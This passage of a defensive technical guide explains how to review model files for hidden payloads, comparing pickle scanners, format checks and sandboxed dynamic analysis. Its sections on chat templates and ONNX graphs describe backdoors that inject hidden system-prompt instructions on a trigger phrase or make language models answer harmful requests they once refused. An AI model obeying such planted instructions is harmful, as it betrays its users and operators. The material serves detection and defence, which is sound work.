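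Python code can add attributes to an object while a program runs, so an analysis of the source code will miss some legitimate callables. When a file imports something outside the policy, PickleBall therefore puts an inert placeholder in the object and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many of the missed callables belong to leftover training records, which the model can run without.

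To test the design, Kellas and colleagues chose 16 libraries and collected 252 benign models made with them. They counted a load as successful only if the model then gave the same output as after an ordinary load.

| Tool | Design | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Benign models passed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist scanner | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| Weights-only unpickler | Fixed allowlist | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
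| PickleBall | Allowlist computed for each library | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall typically errs by refusing a benign model when the library's code does not fully describe the model's files. YOLO models accounted for 44 of the 51 failures. The policy listed a component under its full name, `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but some model files used the name `models.common.Conv`. Three PyAnnote models and one flair model failed because they used an object attached after the model was created. Two models from the speech library MeloTTS loaded correctly but then tried to open a second pickle that the policy did not cover.

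PickleBall missed none of the 84 malicious models, but even if they were a random sample of all malicious pickles, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. PickleBall's design is a better reason for confidence than this count, because a payload can only call functions on the short list. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, as attackers do in other kinds of software, but they knew of no such attack on pickled models.

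Ohayon and colleagues point out that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so an attacker who compromised the library could get hostile callables onto the list. But anyone who uses the model has to run that library anyway. They also object to the effort involved, which is a bigger problem for an ordinary reviewer. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work, and each new version of a library needs a new policy.

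### A classifier that counts opcodes

SafePickle, proposed by Ohayon and colleagues, uses a machine-learning classifier instead of a list of callables. The classifier's only input is each opcode's share of all the opcodes in the file. The researchers collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, translated each into Python code and read the code to label the file. They judged 648 benign and 79 malicious. They trained several classifiers on part of this collection, and the best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

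The random forest caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test set and passed 96.92% of the clean ones. Ohayon and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score of 90.01%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The SafePickle paper reports an F1 score of 90.01% for its classifier and scores of between 7.23% and 62.75% for existing scanners on the same collection, but this comparison overstates SafePickle's advantage. The 90.01% is the average of the classifier's F1 for malicious files and its much higher F1 for clean files, whereas the scores for scanners such as PickleScan cover malicious files only. The published rates are consistent with a test set of only 16 malicious files, of which the classifier caught 14, and 130 clean ones, of which it wrongly flagged four. These counts give an F1 of about 82% for malicious files, which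 is still higher than the scanners' scores on this collection.

As a harder test, Ohayon and colleagues ran the SafePickle classifier on the PickleBall models, which came from another source and played no part in its training. It caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the clean ones. PickleScan, which uses a simple denylist, caught 97.18% and passed 92.55%. The paper gives F1 scores of 81.22% for SafePickle, 86.79% for PickleScan and 76.09% for PickleBall. SafePickle's score is hard to reconcile with its error rates, which give an F1 of about 59% for malicious files when applied to the 82 malicious and 255 benign files that the paper lists.

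When the researchers trained the same type of classifier on the PickleBall models instead, it passed 96.15% of the clean ones, so the poor result came from the change of source. A classifier that uses only opcode frequencies learns what is normal in its training collection, and it may treat files from an unfamiliar library as abnormal. It also cannot distinguish two files with the same opcodes in the same proportions, even if one calls `complex` and the other calls a destructive function.

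SafePickle did better on files that other tools could not read. Ohayon and colleagues recreated nine malicious files that an earlier study had designed to defeat scanners, and SafePickle detected all nine. It also caught all five malicious files in a separate set of real malware, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. These samples are small, and the paper leaves attackers who deliberately alter opcode frequencies to future work. The dataset is public but the code is proprietary, so reviewers would have to rebuild the method to use it.

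### When a scanner and a loader read a file differently

PickleScan has to interpret a file the same way PyTorch does, or it may never reach the payload, however good its list of callables is. In December 2025 JFrog published three flaws in PickleScan, two of which arose because the two programs read files differently. In one case, they used different evidence to decide the file's type, so PickleScan applied the wrong reading method and stopped with an error, while PyTorch loaded the file normally. In the other, PickleScan stopped scanning archives that had a kind of inconsistency PyTorch ignores.

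The third flaw was in the denylist. PickleScan compared the full names of modules, so it did not recognise some submodules of the modules on its list. It rated a file with such an import as suspicious instead of dangerous, so a user who blocked only dangerous files would have let the file through.

JFrog gave all three flaws a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It reported them in June 2025 to PickleScan's maintainers, who fixed them in version 0.0.31, released on 2 September, three months before the details became public. Anyone who still runs an older version is exposed. Ohayon and colleagues tested version 0.0.30, so the SafePickle results don't reflect these fixes.

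In February 2026, Ohayon and colleagues reported that Hugging Face runs PickleScan, ModelScan and a proprietary JFrog scanner on every uploaded file. PickleScan's report lists the imports it found, which a reviewer can check independently, while the other two scanners give only a verdict. PickleScan still had gaps after it was repaired. The platform's scanners missed the fake Qwen2 model, which appeared six months after the fix.

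Other scanners have had similar weaknesses. Cisco wrote a program that generates unusual pickle files and ran them through its own scanner, which crashed on some of them. Its engineers changed the scanner to continue after unexpected input. They also recommended the program to the developers of open-source scanners.

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a comparison from the SANS Institute, found such differences between tools in everyday use. Nice prepared clean and poisoned models in three common ways of saving pickle data and examined them with Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and Python's disassembler. Static tools could detect the injected code, but some flagged too many benign models and others missed poisoned models saved in particular ways. Nice concludes that passing or failing a model based on a single tool's result is brittle.

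### Reaching a verdict on a file

If a repository also has the same weights in SafeTensors, it is simplest to use that copy and delete the pickle. Otherwise, the reviewer scans each pickle with at least two tools that work differently, such as an up-to-date denylist scanner and Fickling's allowlist.

Reviewers should not treat a file as safe if its scan ends in an error. JFrog advises organisations to remove a model immediately if an automated scan fails for any reason, and two of the PickleScan flaws show why. A damaged download can also cause an error, so reviewers should first compare the file's hash with the publisher's and download the file again if the two differ.

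If the tools flag an import or the weights-only unpickler rejects one, the reviewer needs to find out why the file contains it. The disassembly shows the callable's name and usually its arguments, and the library's source code shows whether a model of this type needs it. A callable from the model's own library, with arguments that describe a layer or a setting, is probably legitimate, but one that starts processes, opens network connections or evaluates text as code has no role in restoring weights. If the reviewer concludes that the import is safe, the client can add that one callable to the allowlist in PyTorch or Fickling, which is much safer than turning the check off.

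The report should give the name, version and settings of each tool and the full list of imports it found. If one of those imports later turns out to be dangerous, the client can search the saved lists for it without scanning every model again.

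## Inspecting other file formats, bundled code and settings

Most other formats give an attacker less room than pickle, because they mainly store numbers and a description of the model. They still leave three separate risks:

- Some formats can hold code, or operations that act on the machine, by design. A hostile file in such a format works even if the loader has no bugs.
- The parser, the part of the loader that interprets the file, may have a memory error. A malformed file can then crash the program or take control of it.
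- A graph or chat template can change the model's behaviour using only ordinary operations, without running any foreign code.

A scan for dangerous imports helps only against hostile code. Reviewers guard against parser errors by keeping software up to date, and they find altered graphs and templates mainly by comparing them with a trusted copy.

### SafeTensors

SafeTensors is the simplest format to inspect. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor (block of weights). The rest of the file is raw numbers.

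The table shows a complete file of 72 bytes. It holds one tensor, named `a`, with two 32-bit numbers.

| Bytes | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 56 | Length of the header |
| 8–63 | `{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` and two spaces | Description of `a` |
| 64–71 | Two numbers of four bytes each | The weights |

The offsets count from the start of the data, not the start of the file, according to the format's README on Docs.rs. Tensor `a` therefore starts at offset 0, although its first byte is byte 64 of the file.

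A parser should make four checks before it uses any of these values:

1. The header fits in the space after the first eight bytes. The format's own library also limits headers to 100 MB, according to the copy of the README on GitLink.
2. The header starts with `{` and is valid JSON.
3. Each tensor's offsets match its shape and number type.
4. Every tensor lies inside the data, and no two tensors overlap.

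The third check is a multiplication:

end offset − start offset = number of values × bytes per value

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an entry from the language model GPT-2 with 768 values of four bytes each, which should take up 3,072 bytes. Its start and end offsets, 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, differ by exactly that amount. A reviewer can run this check on every tensor after downloading only the header. Bytes that no tensor uses are also worth looking for, because they have no purpose in a model and could hide other data.

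These checks cannot reveal a backdoor in the weights, and they do not cover other files in the repository, such as Python code or a chat template.

A flaw in PyTorch's weights-only unpickler shows why the size check matters. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, the unpickler did not properly check that the declared number of values matched the data in the file. It also applied some opcodes to the wrong kinds of object, which could corrupt memory. An attacker who got someone to load a malicious file might have been able to run code, even with weights-only loading on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) dates the advisory to 27 January 2026. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, so a client who relies on weights-only loading needs that version or later.

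### GGUF files and their parsers

A GGUF file holds everything needed to run a model: weights, tokenizer, architecture settings and chat template. Only the template is a program, so the main danger in the rest of the file is data that triggers a bug in the parser.

Most people run these files with llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++. It uses the counts, shapes and types in the header to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, which describes ten flaws in the program, explains that llama.cpp can read or write outside its memory if it does not check these fields against the actual length of the data.

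One common error of this kind is an integer overflow. A computer stores a size in a fixed number of bits, so a calculated size that is too large wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes the file's contents past the end of it. An attacker who controls those contents may be able to take over the program.

Developers have repaired this parser repeatedly. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* reports that a researcher disclosed memory errors to them on 23 January 2024 and that patches followed six days later. In June 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) described an overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary, and in July OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) described an integer overflow elsewhere in the parser. The July fix was incomplete, and a file could still write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of a buffer,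 according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) dates that advisory to 12 March 2026 and lists build b8146 as the fix. In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) described a flaw in build b5693 and earlier that can make the program stop.

*Security Advisory* (2026), a post to the public oss-security mailing list, claims that six more checks are missing. The sender published it on the day of the discovery, without confirmation from the maintainers, so the claims need independent testing. One of the checks reportedly missing is a limit on the number of tensor dimensions in the Python GGUF reader. The C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, but without such a limit in the Python reader, a malformed file could make an inspection tool try to read about 32 GB. Reviewers should therefore inspect GGUF files in an isolated environment with a memory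 limit.

The review report should record the build of llama.cpp that the client runs, including any copy bundled inside another program. It should also record the build of any other program that handles GGUF files, such as Ollama. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) describes a flaw in Ollama's GGUF processing that leaks the server's memory.

### Altered chat templates

The serving program runs the chat template on every request, so one risk is that the template contains hostile code. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, allowed a template to run commands on the machine. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw, and a sandbox that limits what templates can do prevents such attacks in general.

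The other risk is that a template can tamper with the model's input. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because writing that input is the template's normal function. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates so that a chosen phrase in the user's message added hidden instructions to the system prompt, the text that specifies how a model should behave. They did not change the weights, and the templates used only standard features of the template language.

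Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In a separate test, the models inserted the attacker's web addresses into their answers more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent, so ordinary quality tests would not reveal the change.

They also tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On the benchmark AgentDojo, the altered template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task in 69% of triggered cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Defences that look for hostile instructions in users' messages or retrieved documents made little difference, because the template adds its instructions elsewhere. On a second benchmark, one defence lowered the attack's success rate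 against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag an altered model that the researchers uploaded. The scanners look for malware signatures and unsafe code in saved objects, and a few extra lines of plain text match neither. *BadTemplate* (2026), which tested a similar attack on six open and three closed models, points out that templates usually accompany the tokenizer, so a repository with SafeTensors weights needs the same check as GGUF files.

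The best check is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. A comparison makes the attack obvious, though it is otherwise easy to miss because it added fewer than ten lines to templates that may have hundreds. The reviewer should look especially for a condition that checks the user's words and, if met, adds text to the system prompt. Automated tools can search for the same pattern, but Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects the search can disguise the pattern.

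They also object that comparison produces too many false alarms to work at scale, because organisations often customise templates for good reasons. This is a bigger problem for a hub than for someone reviewing one model, who only has to read the lines that differ. Even at scale the reading may be manageable, because Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. An organisation could keep hashes of the templates it has read and examine only new ones.

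If nobody can explain why the template differs from the official one, the client can run the model with the official template instead. Testing the altered template on sample messages is a weaker check, because it will probably miss the trigger. None of these steps helps if the original publisher wrote the hostile template.

### Graphs in ONNX and SavedModel

ONNX is an open format for moving models between programs, and SavedModel is the format of Google's TensorFlow library. Both store the architecture as a graph of operations, so whoever produces the file controls the model's calculations as well as its weights.

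The reviewer first lists every operation in the graph. Some TensorFlow operations can read or write files, so a SavedModel can affect the machine without containing any Python code. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites research in which such a model contained hostile operations that did not change its predictions. The reviewer should be able to explain any operation that accesses files, the network or Python. ONNX's standard operations only perform calculations, but a custom operation needs a separate code library, which the reviewer must also examine. An ONNX file may also store its weights in other files, and the reviewer should check that their paths stay inside the model's folder.

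A backdoor in the graph does not need any of these unusual operations. Childress and colleagues describe a typical design in which an extra branch receives the same input as the rest of the network. The branch outputs zero for normal inputs, leaving the result unchanged, but overrides the result when the trigger is present. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) showed that an altered ONNX graph could make two small language models answer most of the harmful requests they had previously refused.

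A scan for dangerous imports misses a backdoor built into a model's computation graph because the graph imports nothing and uses the same kinds of operations as any other model, such as addition, multiplication and comparison. Comparing the weights with the originals also misses the backdoor if the attacker changed only the graph.

Retraining, which can remove some backdoors in weights, also fails to remove graph backdoors. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. A graph backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of a backdoor in the weights fell below 2%. Retraining changed only the weights, so the branch remained in the graph.

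### Comparing a graph with the published architecture

Reading a large graph by eye is unreliable. In a user study cited by Childress and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. A comparison with a reference graph is more likely to find it:

1. Build the model from the original publisher's code and export it, using the same exporter version and settings as the suspect file if these are known.
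2. Compare the number of operations of each type in the two graphs.
3. Compare the links between them, looking for extra branches, shortcuts from input to output and operations that switch a path on or off.
4. Compare the constants, which are fixed values stored in the graph, and find out what any additional ones do.

Exporters and optimisers rearrange graphs to make them faster, so some differences will be harmless. These tools can also introduce faults. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of the ONNX Optimizer on more than 500 models, in which the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classification networks changed. A difference is therefore a reason to trace the affected part of the graph.

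Childress and colleagues consider comparison a good first check but warn that it can miss logic spread over many layers. It can also fail if the reference is compromised. An altered compiler, the program that translates a model for particular hardware, can add a branch after the reviewer has approved the source code. The reviewer should therefore compare the version the client will deploy, and should not use the supplier's tools to make the reference.

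If the original weights are available in SafeTensors, it may be easier to discard the suspect graph and export a new one from those weights. For later releases, Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the entire graph, comparing it automatically before each deployment, and creating a public registry of hashes for verified models.

There is little evidence about how common graph backdoors are. By early 2025, the commercial scanner Guardian had flagged 51,700 models on Hugging Face for all kinds of problems. It labelled some ONNX and TensorFlow files as containing architectural backdoors. The survey calls these the first confirmed cases in one passage, but says in another that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them. The files are best treated as suspicious until someone shows that the backdoors can be triggered.

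Graphs can also leak data by accident. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch to save time. Childress and colleagues cite a study that found 269 public ONNX models in which one user's input could affect another's result, because an operation that compresses numbers used values from the whole batch. Reviewers can test for this by running the same input alone and alongside different inputs, then comparing the outputs. Small differences from rounding are normal, but larger differences need investigation.

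### Keras layers that carry code

Keras is a popular library for building neural networks. Its model files describe most layers by type and settings, and the code for those layers comes from the library. The exception is the Lambda layer, which holds a Python function written by the model's author. Keras saves this function as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code. Corgea notes that the Keras documentation calls this "potentially unsafe".

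A setting called `safe_mode` is supposed to refuse such functions, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it:

- A model could misuse Keras's own built-in functions to overwrite files, according to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*. This defeated the fix for an earlier flaw.
- Keras silently ignored the setting for files in its older `.h5` format, as OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reported in September 2025.
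- Another incomplete fix allowed code to run with the setting on, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Safe mode and arbitrary code execution in Keras* (2025), a bulletin from December 2025.
- In version 3.13.0, a Keras file could load a SavedModel from outside the file, and that model could run the attacker's code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462*.
- In version 3.14.0, some functions treated an unset `safe_mode` as if the user had turned it off, as OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) reported in July 2026. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists 3.15.0 as the first version with the fix.

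The July 2026 flaw also affects code that copies a model or rebuilds a single layer, so the reviewer should search the client's programs for these operations as well as ordinary loading. Keeping `safe_mode` on is worthwhile, but this record doesn't justify loading an unknown model outside a sandbox.

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive, so the reviewer can open it and read the configuration without running Keras. Any Lambda layer, custom class or path to another file needs an explanation. If the architecture is public, it is safer to build the model from trusted code and load only the weights from the file.

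### Repositories that ask to run Python code

Some models need calculations that the user's library does not implement. Their publishers put Python files in the repository, and the library downloads and runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The language model DeepSeek-R1 has used such files. The code runs with the user's full privileges, and storing the weights in SafeTensors does not protect against it.

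*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined custom code on five model hubs. It found such code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), 6,165 on OpenCSG (3.20%) and 3,193 on ModelScope (4.65%). Every repository on the much smaller OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub used custom code.

Many of the Python files in these repositories never run during loading. The researchers therefore started from the files that the loader opens and traced which other files their code could reach. This reduced the number of files to scan from 128,487 to 67,009. They scanned those with three tools that look for weaknesses in source code (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) and with YARA, which looks for known malware patterns.

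| Tool | Hugging Face repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, usually harmless (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Unsafe loading of saved objects (65% of classified weaknesses) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through timing (98% of alerts) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83% of matches) |

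These counts are weak evidence of how many repositories are malicious. Most of Bandit's findings are minor, and the YARA matches mainly identify file types or checks for virtual machines. Semgrep's results are more useful to a reviewer. Its main finding, apart from unsafe loading (often of pickles), was code that runs text as a program, which made up 19% of the classified weaknesses. Bandit also found passwords written into the code and downloads without an integrity check. An honest author may have written all of these, but an attacker could exploit some of them.

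The method can miss code that a program creates or imports only while running. ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit found nothing in the files that could run during loading, because these tools mainly examine saved model files. A clean badge on the weights therefore provides almost no information about the accompanying Python code. Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face had documented automated scanning, and none isolated custom code during loading.

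Siddiq and colleagues also read roughly 600 developer discussions. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read metadata, and others confused it with pinning a version. A reviewer should therefore ask why a client has turned it on. If a newer version of the library supports the architecture directly, the client can turn the setting off.

Otherwise, the reviewer reads the code, starting with the files that the loader opens and following their imports. Network connections, new processes, downloads and text that the program runs as code all need a reason. If the model is a copy of a well-known one, comparing it with the original repository shows which lines the copier changed. The client should then pin the reviewed commit, with a separate pin for the code if it is in a different repository from the weights.

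### Checks for each format

Before relying on a scanner, the reviewer should confirm that it supports the format, because a clean result may just mean that the tool could not parse the file. *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* (Chhabria) compares four open-source scanners as of March 2026. PickleScan and Fickling cover none of the formats in the table below, ModelScan covers Keras and SavedModel, and ModelAudit covers all the model formats and chat templates. Chhabria works on ModelAudit, so this is the developer's own comparison. He also reports that harmless ONNX file references, Keras layer settings and GGUF metadata caused false alarms during development, so reviewers should expect to check some flags by hand.

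| Format or file | What it can express | Main checks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTensors | Named blocks of numbers and text metadata | Header length, offsets, shapes, unused bytes | Backdoors in the weights, hostile files beside it |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template | Header fields against file length, parser version, template | Unknown parser errors, backdoors in the weights |
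| Chat template | A program that writes the model's input | Line-by-line comparison with the official template, sandboxed engine | A hostile original, disguised conditions if no original exists |
| ONNX | A graph of operations and weights | Custom operations, external paths, comparison with a reference graph | Logic spread over many layers, backdoors in the weights |
| SavedModel | A graph whose operations may reach files | List of operations, comparison with a reference graph | Misuse of permitted operations, hidden branches, backdoors in the weights |
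| Keras | Layers, settings, weights and sometimes Python code | Lambda layers, custom classes, external paths, library version | New ways around `safe_mode`, backdoors in the weights |
| Python files | Anything the user's account can do | Reading the code that loading can reach, comparison with the original, pinned commit | Code created or downloaded at run time, subtle flaws |

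## Loading the model in a sandbox, and how the scanners compare

A static scanner catches a payload only if it parses the file correctly and recognises the code as hostile. Dynamic analysis requires neither, because it records what the process does. If loading starts a command shell, the record shows it, no matter which Python function launched the shell or how the publisher packed the file. The drawback is that the reviewer has to let the payload run.

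### Setting up and running the model

The test machine should hold no credentials or client data and have no connection to the client's network. Ali and Case used isolated virtual machines. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun used Docker containers in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (2026). Containers start faster but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw could let a payload escape. A virtual machine is therefore the better choice for a model from an unknown publisher. Restoring a clean copy of the machine after each test stops one payload from affecting the next result.

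The reviewer then installs the framework and any other libraries the model needs. Protective settings such as weights-only loading can block a payload before it does anything, leaving nothing to record. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) turned these settings off because users often do so when a harmless model fails to load. A reviewer can run the model once with the client's settings and once without protection.

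Some payloads act only when the model processes an input, so the reviewer should also run the model. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, creates synthetic inputs for this. It reads details such as the image size or vocabulary size from the configuration and generates a random image, token sequence or sound of the right shape. If the configuration is incomplete, ModelShield uses the framework's defaults or looks for words such as "bert" or "whisper" in the folder name.

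### Separating the model's actions from the framework's

The record consists mainly of system calls, the requests a program must make to the kernel to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. PyTorch and its supporting libraries make many of these calls themselves, and loading one model can produce thousands.

Early tracing work shows why searching for suspicious calls is not enough. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 model files and looked for a few such calls, including those that open a network socket or start a program. Their tool flagged 86 files, but only 14 were malicious (16% precision). All 72 false alarms came from processes that opened a socket on their own machine and closed it immediately.

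Digregorio and colleagues reduce this noise by controlling when recording starts. Their tool, RE-MOAT, imports the libraries and checks the hardware first, then records only while the framework loads or runs the model. It compares the recorded actions with an allowlist of those expected for that framework and phase. Each list has 4 to 21 entries. The researchers derived the lists from 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new entry by hand.

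ModelShield instead labels each system call with the operation that caused it. It wraps the framework's loading and inference functions in code that writes a label, identifying the operation and its phase, to a table in the kernel. The table stores the label under the number of the current thread, one of the sequences of instructions that a process can run at the same time. ModelShield also uses eBPF, a Linux feature, to run small monitoring programs in the kernel. Whenever the thread makes a system call, one of these programs looks up the thread's number in the table and attaches the label to the record of the call.

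A payload could break this trail by starting a new thread or process, which would have a new number. ModelShield has three ways of keeping track:

- When a thread or process creates another, an eBPF program copies the parent's label to the child.
- Python may reuse an idle thread for an unrelated task, so ModelShield gives the thread a new label before each task.
- ModelShield keeps a family tree of threads and processes, which it uses to label any calls a child made before it received its own label.

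### Matching ordered patterns

ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour, in classes such as data theft, remote control and ransomware. Each pattern is a sequence of steps. In one pattern for stealing credentials, the process opens a private key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data.

ModelShield checks that related steps involve the same file or network connection, because the order of the steps alone could mislead. For example, a harmless process might read a system file to look up a server's address and then connect to that server to download weights. ModelShield can also compare the number of bytes read with the number sent, allowing for common encodings that make data longer.

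ModelShield doesn't usually count reading a sensitive file as an attack unless the process then does something harmful, such as sending the contents elsewhere. This rule prevents false alarms from frameworks that read such files for ordinary reasons, but ModelShield can miss a payload that stops after reading the file.

The patterns are a denylist of behaviour, so ModelShield can also miss an attack that nobody has described. To look for gaps, Ali and Case gave the language model GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one that ran a system command during the test, and they added a pattern for it. It also raised false alarms, including one with high confidence. RE-MOAT's allowlist does not need a description of each attack, but a change in a framework's normal behaviour could cause false alarms until somebody updates the list.

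### The model that opened a reverse shell

The 10.2 kB file that posed as a 300 MB Qwen2 model shows how the tracking works. The publisher had packed it in an older, tar-based PyTorch format that researchers had already shown could defeat platform scanners. Ali and Case know of no earlier malicious upload that used this format.

The file was too large to trigger ModelShield's rule that flags files under 1 kB, but the record of system calls exposed the payload. While loading the file, the Python process started a second process, which led to a command shell and then to an attempted connection to a server on the internet. ModelShield traced the activity across all four processes back to the original loading call. The shell matched a pattern for malicious code execution, and the connection matched one for remote control.

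Ali and Case reported the model to Hugging Face, which removed it within two days. They also reported the attacker's server to its host, Amazon Web Services, which took action.

### Results on the same 336 files

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with six other tools on the 252 benign and 84 malicious models from PickleBall's evaluation. One of the six was DynaHug, the dynamic tool that Nambiar and colleagues built.

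| Tool | Type | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 | 62% |
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 | 82% |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 | 16 | 83% |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 | 0.8% |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 | 47% |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 84 | 252 | 25% |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 47 | 0 | 100% |

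ModelShield was the only tool that raised no false alarms, but it missed 37 malicious files, while PickleScan missed five. Because the false-alarm result is based on 252 files, ModelShield's actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level.

Some of the poor scores depend on the version or settings, and Fickling's is especially hard to interpret. Ali and Case ran version 0.1.11 and report that it could not parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes. Parsing failures should affect clean and malicious archives alike, so the way the test scored errors may explain part of the result. Digregorio and colleagues ran version 0.1.7 on almost the same collection, and it caught every malicious file but wrongly flagged 96 of 254 benign ones. Fickling can either analyse a file or check imports during loading, so the two tests may also have used different modes. Neither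 result is a reliable guide to how another installation will perform.

ModelAudit flagged some harmless files because they resembled a known PyTorch flaw or because a software version had a known weakness. A warning about an outdated version can be useful in a review, but it does not show that the file is malicious.

### Why ModelShield missed 37 files

Most of the missed files did nothing harmful during the test.

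| Cause | Files | Details |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful action | 23 | 16 printed a message, four wrote a harmless file, and three did something else harmless |
| Unsuitable test machine | 9 | Five needed missing software and four targeted Windows |
| Broken payload | 4 | Two contained errors and two needed a file that the publisher had not supplied |
| Wrong label | 1 | The file contained no payload |

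After Ali and Case installed the missing software, ModelShield caught the five files that needed it, raising its total from 47 to 52. Excluding the harmless, broken and mislabelled files leaves 56, so ModelShield's detection rate rose from 84% to 93%. The four it still missed were the Windows payloads, which its Linux test machine could not run.

A reviewer should therefore treat an error about missing software as an incomplete test. Digregorio and colleagues excluded 10,815 of the 88,789 files they collected from Hugging Face because the files needed extra software, so the test did not show whether those files were clean or malicious.

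### What counts as malicious

A static scanner flags a file that can call a dangerous function, even if the call only prints "hello", while a dynamic tool flags a file when the process that loads it does something harmful or unexpected. Many of the disagreements in the table come from this difference.

Digregorio and colleagues measured how much the definition of "malicious" affects the tools' scores. They removed three Windows payloads from PickleBall's collection and corrected one wrong label, which left 254 benign and 80 malicious models. They scored the tools against these labels, then relabeled as benign 21 malicious files that did no harm and scored the same output again.

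| Tool | Original definition: missed (of 80) | Original definition: false alarms (of 254) | Harmful effects only: missed (of 59) | Harmful effects only: false alarms (of 275) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 16 | 5 | 35 |
| Weights-only unpickler | 0 | 96 | 0 | 117 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 52 | 0 | 73 |
| Fickling 0.1.7 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 117 |
| Casey and colleagues' tracer | 38 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| RE-MOAT | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

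RE-MOAT missed 26% of malicious files under one definition of "malicious" and none under the other, although its output was the same. Its developers prefer the definition under which it missed none, but they published both sets of results and did not adjust the tool between them.

The broader definition is safer for deciding whether to use a model. A legitimate model doesn't need to run text as code to print a message, and whoever added that code could replace it with something worse in the next version. The narrower definition is more useful when someone has already loaded the file and the client wants to know whether it caused damage.

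### A classifier trained on normal behaviour

DynaHug learns how models normally behave during loading, rather than using a list of attacks or permitted actions. To build it, Nambiar and colleagues recorded which system calls popular models made while loading, and how often. They then trained a separate one-class classifier for each task, such as text generation. This type of classifier learns from normal examples and flags anything that differs too much from them.

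In their test on text-generation models, DynaHug wrongly flagged one of 2,025 benign models and missed 14 of 2,025 malicious ones. A version that recorded only whether each call occurred, not how often, missed 339. But the researchers made 2,000 of the malicious models by inserting payloads into clean ones, and they used some payloads from the same source to choose the classifier's settings. On real malware for another task, DynaHug caught only 13 of 17 models.

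This makes it less surprising that DynaHug flagged all 336 files in Ali and Case's comparison. They attribute the result to its classifier, which was trained on text-generation models and treated models from other tasks and libraries as abnormal. The test machine may also have contributed, since Nambiar and colleagues warn that the recorded calls vary with the software environment and hardware. A reviewer using DynaHug should train it on clean models of the same type as the one under review, on the machine that will run the test, and check it on other clean models before trusting its flags.

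### Results on public models

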